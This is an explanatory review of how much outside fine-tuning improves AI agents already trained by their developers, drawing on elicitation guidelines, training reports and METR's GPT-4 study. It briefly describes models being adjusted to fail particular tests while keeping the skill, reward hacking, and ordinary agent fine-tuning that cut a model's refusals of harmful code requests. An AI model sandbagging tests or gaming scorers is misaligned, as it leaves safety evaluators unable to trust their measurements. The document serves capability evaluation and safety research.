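# Does outside fine-tuning still improve AI agents that developers have already trained as agents?

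## What agent fine-tuning is and why its gains might shrink

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, until the task ends. Agent fine-tuning is further training that makes an existing model better at this kind of work. Companies do it to build specialised products, academics to study training methods, and safety evaluators to find out what a model could do beyond its released behaviour. In 2023, most of the models available to these groups had learned to answer questions in a chat window but had little practice with tools or long tasks. Large developers now give their models a lot of that practice before release, so it is no longer obvious how much an outsider can add.

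For example, an agent might be asked to fix a Python function that counts the days between two dates. A user reports that it returns 365 for 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024, when the right answer is 366. A program gives the model this report and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model writes a command to search the project for the function, and the program runs it and adds the output to the model's input. The model opens the file, finds a line that multiplies the years by 365, rewrites it and runs the project's tests. One test fails because a second function relied on the old line. The model fixes that function too, runs the tests again and submits its changes.

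The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the program around the model that supplies the prompt, the tools, the memory and the loop. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. A score measures the model and harness together. If the harness had cut long test outputs short, the same model might never have seen the failing test and would then have produced a broken repair.

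### Two ways to change the weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any given text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights so that the model imitates successful examples. The trainer collects trajectories that ended in success, which can come from people, a stronger model or the same model's occasional successes. Software then steps through each trajectory and adjusts the weights slightly to make each token more probable given the text before it. Trainers usually skip the text that came from tools, because the model should learn to run tests, not to invent their results. Training on a single repaired function teaches the model almost nothing, but training on ten thousand repairs teaches it the habits they share, such as searching before editing and rerunning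 the tests after each change.

Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) trains a model on its own scored attempts at a task, without example solutions to copy. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the computing platform on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its agents, divides the process into three stages. In the rollout, the current model attempts the task inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own copy of the project. In reward computation, software scores the attempt from signals such as exit codes and the share of tests that pass. The policy update then changes the model's weights, and the loop starts again with the changed model.

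DeepSeek's update algorithm compares several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the "advantage" of an attempt as its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose the model tries the date repair eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the two successes more probable and those of the six failures less probable, with a limit on how far one batch can move the model. Groups are larger in practice. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 1,024 trajectories per batch, and scored them by running the code.

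Under this formula, if all 64 attempts at a task succeed, or all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards give the update no direction. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen developers ran their coding tasks through the starting model before training it and discarded those that were too easy or too hard. As a developer's own training enables a model to solve more ordinary tasks every time, outsiders have to look harder for tasks that can still improve it.

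SFT is cheaper for an outsider because it needs only text, while agentic RL needs running sandboxes, often thousands at a time. Moonshot AI, which developed the research agent *Kimi Researcher*, argues that the expense is worth it because SFT data are tied to particular tool versions and generalise poorly when the tools change, whereas a model that learns by trial and error adapts. Moonshot was defending its own method, but its point about tools matters for an evaluator whose harness differs from the one that produced the training data.

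### Why evaluators fine-tune

Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance on a task, such as better prompts, a better harness, more attempts, or fine-tuning. Latent capability is performance that a model could reach with feasible further elicitation but does not show as released. An evaluator who tests only the released model may therefore underestimate how well it will perform for others. Anyone who has stolen the weights, or downloaded them after the developer published them, can train the model further, and the developer may do so in its next update.

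ARC Evals, which later became METR, set out this reasoning in its elicitation guidelines and gave two more reasons to fine-tune. Even when nobody can touch the weights, many users trying many prompts will find tricks that one evaluator missed. An outside evaluator may also suspect that a developer has adjusted the model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying skill, and fine-tuning makes this kind of cheating harder. ARC Evals asks for at least basic fine-tuning in instruction following, tool use and general agency. By the end, evaluators should be able to say that they do not expect another team to improve much on their score.

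The same guidelines sort an agent's failures by how easily further work could fix them. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, such as when the model refuses, waits for a confirmation that will never come, formats a tool call wrongly, or describes a repair instead of making it. A little training or a better harness fixes these across tasks. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept or loses track of something it learned earlier. In between are tradeoffs, where a correction helps on some tasks and hurts on others. ARC Evals called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the classes are valid. The classes are still useful for thinking about where gains from outside fine-tuning come from.

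There was also evidence that such gains could be large and take little compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed post-training enhancements such as tool use, prompting methods, harnesses and better fine-tuning data. To compare gains on different tests, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the enhancement as a plain model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. One case was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above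 20, and the fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% of the compute used in Toolformer's original training.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, ran no experiments and put little weight on any single estimate. They recommended a "safety buffer", with protective measures that start at capability levels below the dangerous ones, because many actors could afford the enhancements needed to reach those levels. But Toolformer started from a model with no training in tool use.

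### What developers now do before release

That starting point has become rare among large models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a pipeline that synthesises agent data on a large scale, followed by a reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek built over 1,800 environments and 85,000 complex prompts, and spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage. That share covers reasoning and general tasks as well as agent work, but it is still more than ten times the 1% that Davidson and colleagues took as the usual upper end for fine-tuning.

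DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of six domains, three of them kinds of agent work (general agent tasks, coding and search). The specialists then generated training data for one final model, which performed only slightly worse than they did, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. An outsider who fine-tunes the final model to be a coding agent is therefore repeating a specialisation that DeepSeek has already carried out and built into the model. The performance comparison is DeepSeek's own and covers only domains that it chose.

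In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's team drew over 100,000 coding tasks from real GitHub issues and ran more than 10,000 containers at once. They found that extra compute for agentic RL on code also improved performance on other kinds of agent task, mathematics and general reasoning. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's developers moved from the self-distillation and outcome supervision of their previous model, GLM-4.5, to asynchronous agentic RL on long tasks. This means the model keeps generating attempts while its weights are being updated, so a few slow tasks do not hold up the rest.

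Huang and colleagues report that one unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 machines, serves some 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once, and that a single job may request 32,000. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for Moonshot's 2026 model across general, agentic and coding domains. The technical blogger codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, cites the full technical report's count of 51,219,741 sandboxes, started from 1,505,678 different images (stored templates). Both developers also use these sandboxes for evaluation, so the counts cover more than training.

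The K3 recipe also varied the harness. According to codepointer, K3's training software could reproduce the harnesses of several commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and different groups of tasks ran in different configurations. One of the easier ways for an outside tuner to improve a model used to be teaching it the quirks of the harness it would be tested in. A model that has already been trained in many harnesses has less of this to learn.

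Some developers start agent training even earlier. Tencent trained *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a small model with just under 2 billion parameters, on agent trajectories in the last stage of pre-training, before any SFT or reinforcement learning. Tencent assembled 200 billion tokens of trajectories, 70 billion of them from code work in several harnesses, and trajectories made up about 60% of the data in that stage. Putting agent practice into pre-training also undermines the older measure, compute-equivalent gain, which compares an enhanced model with a plain one, because there is no longer a plain model to compare with.

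Nearly all these numbers come from Chinese developers of open-weight models, who publish more about their training methods than the leading American companies do. DeepSeek's team blamed the gap between open and closed models partly on too little spending on post-training, so they evidently assume that closed developers spend more.

### A hypothesis and its rivals

This suggests that outside fine-tuning now adds less because the developer has already taught the skills that an outsider would teach. A reward for passing tests penalises a model that gives up early, waits for permission or describes a repair without making it. Large-scale in-house agent training should therefore remove most of the failures that ARC Evals classes as spurious, which evaluators with small budgets used to fix for quick gains, and leave mainly the real ones.

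There are also reasons to doubt that the gains will shrink. Developers train for the work their customers want, and an evaluator may care about a narrow skill, such as a type of cyberattack, that the developer left out or taught the model to refuse. General agent skill might even make narrow training more effective, because the model no longer has to learn how to operate a computer. And gains have not vanished everywhere. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), an open framework for agentic RL, raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a recent small model from Alibaba, from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that the model must fix so that tests pass. The training used about 6,000 examples and no SFT.

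The dispute is over the residual gain, which is how much outside fine-tuning raises the score of a model its developer has already trained as an agent. A small residual gain fits the hypothesis, but it could have at least three other causes. Separately, a short test may be too noisy to detect the gain.

Gains from fine-tuning may shrink because models are already near the highest score the test allows. If faulty scorers reject correct work on 10 of 100 tasks, correct work can score at most 90%, so a model at 85% can gain only 5 points, however much its ability improves. ARC Evals lists incorrect automatic scoring among the bugs that evaluators should look for.

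The tuning may also have been weak because it used too few tasks, tasks of the wrong difficulty, or an unstable training run. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek's developers found that the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them could send the same token through different sub-networks, and that making both use the same ones was crucial for stable training. An outsider who did not know this could mistake a failed run for evidence that the model could not improve further.

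Restricted access to the weights is another obstacle. Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples or a scoring program and the developer's software does the training, within limits on method, length and subject. The results then reflect what the service permits, whereas someone who stole the weights would not face those limits.

Measurements can also overstate the gains from fine-tuning. A model may learn to satisfy the scorer without doing the task (reward hacking), and Agent Lightning includes safeguards against this. The training tasks may also resemble the test tasks so closely that the measured gain does not carry over to other tasks.

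### Three quantities and three units

Discussions of remaining capability often fail to distinguish the gain one outsider measured, the gain the developer's next round of training would bring, and total latent capability. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on a set of agent tasks at release. An evaluator trains it on 5,000 tasks and reaches 64%. The developer then runs another round of agentic RL with a hundred times as many tasks and publishes an update that scores 74%. A year later, somebody combines still more training with a better harness and gets 81% from the original weights.

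The evaluator's residual gain of 4 points is one measurement of headroom, the largest gain that a stated method and budget could still produce. A more skilful team with the same 5,000 tasks might have gained 7. The developer's next round added 14 points, so latent capability at release was at least 81%, and nobody could have inferred that from the evaluator's result. Similarly, in 2024 OpenAI's further training improved GPT-4 more than METR's own work on the model did.

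The effect of a developer's next round of agent training is hard to measure from outside, because successive releases seldom differ in agent training alone. DeepSeek gave V3.2 a new attention mechanism and additional pre-training before post-training began, and Moonshot changed both architecture and data between Kimi K2 and K3. The difference in score between two such releases reflects all of these changes. The effect is easier to isolate when a developer reports a round of agentic RL on a fixed model. *SWE-Universe*, from Alibaba, reports a 10-point gain from such a round on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. Alibaba then applied the same method to its flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

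Whether a gain looks small can depend on the unit. Gains are usually measured in percentage points, the difference between two success rates. They can also be measured as the share of failures eliminated or as the change in log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. In the table, the first two rows are made-up examples and the third is the result for Qwen3.5-9B.

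| Change in success rate | Percentage points | Share of failures removed | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 30 | 33% | 1.79 |
| 80% to 85% | 5 | 25% | 0.35 |
| 41.8% to 56.4% (*Agent Lightning v1.0*) | 14.6 | 25% | 0.59 |

The rise from 10% to 40% is six times the rise from 80% to 85% in percentage points and about five times in log-odds, but only a third larger in the share of failures removed. The Agent Lightning gain is almost three times the gain in the second row in percentage points, but the share of failures removed is the same.

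A model that starts at 80% cannot match a 30-point gain from 10% to 40%, because only 20 points remain. It would have to reach 86.7% to remove the same share of its failures, one third, and 96% to match the rise in log-odds. Its actual score of 85% falls just short on the first measure and far short on the second. The comparison by share of failures removed reverses if broken scorers make 10 of every 100 tasks impossible to pass. Only failures on the other 90 tasks can then be removed, so the rise from 80% to 85% removes half of them, while the rise from 10% to 40% removes three-eighths.

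## Small open models, where agent fine-tuning adds most

The basic method for outside fine-tuning dates from 2023, when two research projects, FireAct and AgentTuning, had GPT-4 work through agent tasks and trained much smaller open models to reproduce its trajectories. AgentTuning took its tasks from AgentBench, a set of test environments that includes a simulated web shop, a database and a command line. The project trained Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and released the results as AgentLM.

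Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, retested the three AgentLM models on AgentBench. In the web shop, the models scored 55.2, 61.2 and 50.2 out of 100, from smallest to largest, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 46. All three scored below GPT-3.5 on the command line and the database. The largest came closest, with 22.2 against GPT-3.5's 34 on the command line and 42 against 57.3 on the database. Small tuned models could therefore rival a commercial model on some tasks, but these results don't show how much the tuning added, because Gu and colleagues did not run the original Llama 2 models for comparison.

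### The gain on Qwen3-32B

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) developed a training recipe through more than 100 controlled experiments, which they report in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the paper of the OpenThoughts-Agent project. They used it to train Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, on 100,000 trajectories. Its average score on seven current agent benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%, which removed 28% of the failures. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model trained on public data, averaged 40.9%, but it is also a tuned Qwen3-32B, so the 3.9-point difference is between two recipes.

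| Benchmark | Kind of task | Untuned (%) | Tuned (%) | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | 29.1 | 54.0 | 24.9 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | varied command-line work | 7.5 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 20% |
| Aider Polyglot | coding exercises in six languages | 28.9 | 32.4 | 3.5 | 5% |
| BFCL | calling functions correctly | 68.3 | 85.9 | 17.6 | 56% |
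| MedAgentBench | work with medical records | 6.8 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 44% |
| GAIA | general assistant questions | 9.7 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 15% |
| FinanceAgent | financial research | 9.3 | 44.0 | 34.7 | 38% |

The training tasks were software repairs, Linux questions from an internet forum and questions about a cryptocurrency, but the two largest gains in points were on medical records and financial research. The model cannot have learned much medicine from these tasks, so it must have learned something more general about working as an agent. Part of that may be specific to the harness. Raoof and colleagues collected the training trajectories in a harness called Terminus-2 and also ran the tuned model in it on all seven benchmarks, so the model issued commands and read results the same way throughout. The smallest gain was on Aider Polyglot, which mostly tests writing and editing code. Qwen3-32B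 could probably do that about as well before the training.

### How the gain depends on the data

Before the large run, Raoof and colleagues tested each ingredient on the smaller Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 trajectories and about 160 GPU-hours per trial. The choice of tasks mattered most. They compared 95 sources of tasks under the same training settings. The model trained on the best source solved 32.3% of a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, while the model trained on the worst solved none. The worst source was AgentTuning-OS, evidently named after the command-line tasks of the 2023 project. GLM-4.7, a recent model, generated the trajectories for every source, so the poor result came from the old tasks rather than an old teacher model. An evaluator who chose that source would have concluded that fine-tuning could barely improve Qwen3-8B at software repair.

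GPT-5.3-Codex does better than GLM-4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the student trained on GPT-5.3-Codex's trajectories did about 5% worse there than the student trained on GLM-4.7's. Raoof and colleagues also tried several filters on finished trajectories. Dropping those with fewer than five turns improved scores most, and the improvement persisted when they held the total amount of training text constant.

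Fine-tuning on more data raises the score, but a small amount can lower it. According to OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-32B*, the model's published description, the untuned Qwen3-32B solved 26.7% of the SWE-bench sample and 13.7% of TBLite, a set of 100 easier command-line tasks. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-1K* reports that 1,000 training examples raised the TBLite score to 21.0% but lowered the SWE-bench score to 19.0%. After 100,000 examples, the model solved 55.7% of the SWE-bench sample, about twice the untuned rate, and 41.3% of TBLite. An evaluation that stopped at 1,000 examples would have found that training made the model worse at software repair.

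Scores were still rising at the largest dataset size. Going from 31,600 to 100,000 examples added 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which implies earlier scores of about 48.0% and 21.2%. Between 1,000 and 31,600 examples, the SWE-bench sample score rose nearly 10 points each time the data slightly more than tripled. Raoof and colleagues have not tested whether scores keep rising with millions of trajectories.

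More data did not always help. Increasing the number of trajectories for the same tasks from 31,600 to 100,000 produced gains within the margin of error. Drawing on 16 sources of tasks instead of four lowered the score on every benchmark. Scores did improve when a language model reworded the 997 cryptocurrency questions into over 21,000 versions, without adding any new underlying problems. The useful variety was therefore partly in how the tasks were phrased, and a model trained this way may simply become less dependent on particular wording.

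The untuned score can vary as much as the tuned one. OpenThoughts' earlier release, *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*, lists the untuned Qwen3-32B at 5.7% on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. The later figure of 26.7% comes from a sample of 100 tasks, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 21-point difference, so the test settings probably changed. Measured from 5.7%, the gain to 55.7% would be 50 points instead of 29.

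### One recipe, several starting models

Testing whether gains shrink as developers do more agent training of their own requires applying the same recipe to different models. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with SFT in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained three small open models on examples of web browsing, and the same three on examples of solving tasks by writing code. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the code examples. They tested the browsing agents on WebArena-Lite and the code-writing agents on MINT-ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation.

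In *NINJA*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find the code that needs repair in a codebase. A navigator agent searches for suspicious files, and separate inspector agents examine the functions in each file without carrying the navigator's full history. The researchers first trained the models on successful trajectories from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then used agentic RL. The RL reward depended on both how much the locations the agent named overlapped with those the real repair changed and what share of its tool calls ran properly. They kept every codebase used in the tests out of the training data.

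They applied this to Qwen3-14B and to Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Alibaba's coding model of the same generation. The coding model started out much stronger as an agent. In the list that accompanies OpenThinker-Agent-v1, it scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified without any outside training. Qwen3-32B, a general model, reached 48% after training on 31,600 outside trajectories, so outside training brought it to about the level that Alibaba's own training had given the coding model. The coding model was tested in the OpenHands harness instead of Terminus-2, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

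The *NINJA* rows in the table come from SWE-bench Lite and show how often the agent located the right files or functions within its first five answers.

| Test | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.42 | 22.42 | 20.0 | 20% |
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.03 | 7.27 | 4.2 | 4% |
| WebArena-Lite | GLM-4-9B | 5.45 | 16.97 | 11.5 | 12% |
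| MINT-ALFWorld | GLM-4-9B | 22.58 | 72.58 | 50.0 | 65% |
| MINT-ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 41.12 | 70.16 | 29.0 | 49% |
| MINT-ALFWorld | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.80 | 83.87 | 33.1 | 67% |
| MINT-ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.16 | 85.48 | 15.3 | 51% |
| *NINJA*, files | Qwen3-14B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 11.3 | 40% |
| *NINJA*, files | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 79.3 | 90.6 | 11.3 | 55% |
| *NINJA*, functions | Qwen3-14B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 3% |
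| *NINJA*, functions | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 71.1 | 77.3 | 6.2 | 21% |

Llama-3.1-8B is missing from the MINT-ALFWorld rows because Hahm and colleagues give two different scores for the tuned model. One is 71.77%, the same as its untuned score, and the other is 84.3%, so its gain was between zero and 12.5 points.

On MINT-ALFWorld, models with higher starting scores mostly gained fewer points. A model that started at 23% gained 50 points, while one that started at 70% gained 15. Fine-tuning removed between 49% and 67% of each model's failures, and this share did not decline as starting scores rose. That is what one would expect if a fixed recipe repairs about the same fraction of each model's failures. On WebArena-Lite, the three models started within about 3 points of each other, but their gains differed by a factor of almost five, so something other than the starting score must have mattered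 there.

In *NINJA*, the coding specialist gained as many points as the general model at finding files and more at finding functions, although it started higher on both. This counts against the idea that prior agent training uses up the gain. SFT alone lifted the specialist by only 3.0 points on files and 0.7 on functions, and agentic RL supplied the rest. SFT had little to add because the untrained specialist was already only about 5 points behind the teacher, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 84.0% on files and 76.3% on functions in the same harness. RL does not depend on the teacher's level, and the specialist finished above Claude Haiku 4.5. A large gap to the teacher does not guarantee a large gain either, since Qwen3-14B was 26 points behind on functions and gained 1.5.

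Fang and colleagues also gave the specialist the same training in OrcaLoca, a single-agent harness. Its score rose from 64.0% to 74.5% on files and from 39.0% to 45.5% on functions, which removed 29% and 11% of the failures. The gains in points are close to those in the *NINJA* harness, although function scores were far lower in OrcaLoca both before and after training. Moving the specialist from OrcaLoca to *NINJA* without this training added 32 points on functions, about five times what training added in either harness.

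### When tuning lowered the score

The clearest pattern comes from a second experiment, in which Gu and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3 on the same set of trajectories. They tested the models in the ten environments of AgentGym, a collection of games, simulations and tool-use tasks. The plain average across environments rose from 27.5 to 42.8 for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model at the start. Gemma 3 12B barely changed, from 42.6 to 43.3. Qwen3-8B fell from 57.6 to 54.3 and Qwen3-14B from 64.8 to 61.6.

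Those averages combine very large gains and losses in individual environments. In AgentGym's web shop, all four models ended between 85 and 89, and Qwen3-14B had started at 9.6. But Qwen3-14B also went from solving every task in Maze and Wordle before the training to solving 32% of each afterwards. Gemma 3 12B dropped from 85 to 15 on questions about films. These environments have few tasks, and in Maze and Wordle the scores move in steps of 4 points, but noise could not plausibly explain a 68-point fall. SFT trains a model to reproduce the teacher's steps even when its own were better, so a model that already performs well has more to lose. That would explain why the strongest starting models ended up behind, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

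Fine-tuning lowered scores elsewhere too. Raoof and colleagues tested five earlier tuned versions of Qwen3-32B on Aider Polyglot, and four scored below the untuned model's 28.9%, the lowest at 17.3%. The versions' developers had tuned them mainly for software repair or command-line work. In the *NINJA* study, agentic RL without prior SFT raised the specialist's score on files from 79.3% to 84.8% but lowered its score on functions from 71.1% to 69.5%. Fang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the specialist's tool calls, which sometimes broke the required format or failed to run. A short round of SFT before RL fixes this.

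Refusals also fell in the study by Hahm and colleagues, although the training data contained no harmful tasks. In a test of dangerous code, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 19.9% of harmful requests before training and 3.2% after, while the share it carried out rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. The fall in refusals accounts for at most 17 of the 28 additional points. The rest came from harmful tasks that the model had previously attempted and failed. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on the harmful tasks rose 12 points, while its refusal rate fell only 3 points. So ordinary agent training can raise a dangerous-capability score both by reducing refusals and by making the model better at the harmful tasks it attempts, and a safety evaluator who records only successes cannot tell these effects apart.

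### Learning the interface

Part of a small model's gain comes from learning the names and formats of the test's tools rather than how to use tools in general. Gu and colleagues measured this by renaming the actions in each environment and changing nothing else. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols. Both still gave the model a description of each action. In the AgentBench web shop, the middle-sized AgentLM fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols, while GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored slightly higher with the new names than with the old. In AgentGym's web shop, a tuned model kept writing "click" after the action was renamed, even after feedback from the environment that only "find" and "press" were valid. The symbols may be harder for any model, since GPT-5 mini dropped from 36.2 to 1.3 with them, but it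 lost only 2 points with the synonyms.

Gu and colleagues' data also allow an estimate of how much of a gain remains after the renaming. In SciWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the tuned Qwen3-14B outscored the untuned model by 26.6 points under the original names, 14.3 when both worked with synonyms, and 4.2 when both worked with symbols. In AgentGym's web shop, about nine-tenths of the gain remained. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, a gain of 4.5 points became a loss of 5 or 9. A small gain may therefore come entirely from familiarity with the test.

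To measure this dependence directly, the researchers offered each action under two names at once, the old one and a synonym, and counted how often the model used each. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is the geometric mean across tasks of the ratio of old-name to new-name uses, which keeps a few extreme tasks from dominating. They add 1 to each count so that a zero does not break the calculation. A model that uses the old name nine times and the new one once therefore has a ratio of (9 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 5, on that task. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, the middle-sized AgentLM scored 15.5, against 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for an untuned Qwen3-14B. In AgentBench's web shop, AgentLM's ratio was only about 1, yet its score there had collapsed when the actions were renamed. A preference for familiar names therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The models probably also learned fixed sequences of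 steps that stopped working once a name changed.

The dependence also changes during training. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentTuning data, its database score rose early under the original names but fell under new names. The score under new names recovered with more training. Someone who stopped training at the best early score under the original names would therefore have kept a model that handled new names less well than it would have after more training.

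In-house training across many harnesses, such as Kimi K3's, should shrink this part of the gain first.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

A model that scores low before tuning may have had little agent training, but it may also be smaller, older or unfamiliar with the test's harness. Size alone does not seem to reduce the gain. Within the Qwen3 family, Raoof and colleagues added 22 points to the 32B model with SFT and 18 points to the 8B model with SFT followed by agentic RL. The effects of age and prior training are harder to separate. In the Agent Lightning experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, which is one generation newer, started at 41.8% on SWE-bench Verified, above the much larger Qwen3-32B at 29.1%. It gained 14.6 points, compared with 24.9 for Qwen3-32B. That fits the hypothesis of shrinking gains, but the two experiments used different data, methods and harnesses.

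The training method can matter as much as the model. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on the same expert trajectories in several ways. In their method, the model proposes four next actions at a given step of an expert's trajectory. The software discards any that amount to the expert's choice, then trains the model to prefer the expert's action to the most probable of its own mistakes. This doesn't require running the environment. On τ-bench retail, a customer-service test, the 9B model reached 21.7% with ordinary SFT, 41.4% with this method and 40.0% with online RL. On a tool-use test, the 2B model reached 57.1% with SFT and 90.9% with the new method. Testing only SFT would have underestimated the possible improvement by about 20 points on the first test and 34 on the second.

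The teacher's strength also depends on which model is learning from it, so a study cannot hold it fixed across models. When five models learn from the same trajectories, as in the work of Hahm and colleagues, the teacher is far ahead of some and perhaps level with others. Fit to the interface varies in the same way, since trajectories from the test's own harness help a model that has never seen that harness more than one that has.

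Raoof and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a controlled test of prior agent training, though for another purpose. They applied agentic RL to versions of Qwen3-8B that had received different amounts of agent SFT. The version with no SFT did not benefit, presumably because it failed nearly every task, which left almost no successes to reinforce. The version with a small amount improved most and ended up performing better than the version with a large amount. This suggests that further training adds little before a model can act as an agent, most when it has just learned to, and less after extensive agent training. The experiment covered only one 8B model and one RL recipe, which took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs. That is far less compute than the coding-tool company Cursor used to train its Composer 2 model from an open one.

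## GPT-4 in 2024, when the developer's training outweighed the evaluator's work

The experiments on small open models do not show how much outsiders can improve a large model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions and use tools. METR made an early attempt to measure this in March 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI's own post-training had raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, and METR's further work raised it by another 8. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it as an agent. But METR never trained the model that generated the agent's actions, so the 8-point gain is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning can improve an agent.

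### One model at three stages

METR ran GPT-4 at three stages of its development: the base model, OpenAI's first release from March 2023, and the June 2023 update. The base model had no post-training, so it could continue a text but had not learned to follow instructions. All three share the same pre-training, so any difference between them in the same harness comes from OpenAI's post-training. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model.

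METR's four versions of the harness roughly retraced its development work over the previous year. The simplest gave the model a short explanation of its situation and let it run commands in Bash and Python. The second used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool-calling syntax. The third added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision, along with reworked prompts and changes that made the agent more robust. The fourth added a reward model that chose among eight candidate actions at every step.

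To separate OpenAI's contribution from its own, METR first tested the base model, the March release and the June release in the simplest harness. It then tested the June release in other harnesses. The base model needed help to act as an agent at all, so METR put a few examples of agent behaviour in the model's prompt.

The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families, some written by METR and others taken from public benchmarks. METR ran each task once, or three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, for a total of 249 attempts per agent. Questions and reasoning problems made up 61% of the weight. They included 49 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, 50 difficult science questions that the agent could research online, and 38 rough numerical estimates. Coding and computer administration made up another 36%, with tasks such as repairing a broken server or copying a simple web game. Only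 two tasks involved cybersecurity, and one involved machine learning research.

METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

### The two gains

The base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30±6%. METR's best agent, which used the June release with all the tools and the reward model, reached 38±6%. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks. METR reported that the rise from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant.

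| Source of the gain | Change in success rate | Gain in points | Approximate 95% range | Share of failures removed | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training | 5% to 30% | 26 | 20 to 32 | 26% | 2.10 |
| METR's improvements | 30% to 38% | 8 | 0 to 16 | 11% | 0.36 |

The success rates and the gains in points are METR's, and the 26 presumably comes from unrounded rates. The other columns are calculated from METR's published figures. If the errors in two success rates are independent, the margin of error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For METR's improvements, the margin is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5, so the gain lies between roughly 0 and 16 points. The true range may be narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

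At the upper end of that range, METR would have raised the success rate by about half, from 30% to 46%, so the data cannot show that its work achieved almost nothing. They do support the conclusion that OpenAI contributed more. OpenAI's gain was 18 points larger than METR's, with a margin of error of about 14 points under the same assumption, and it was also larger in log-odds and in the share of failures removed.

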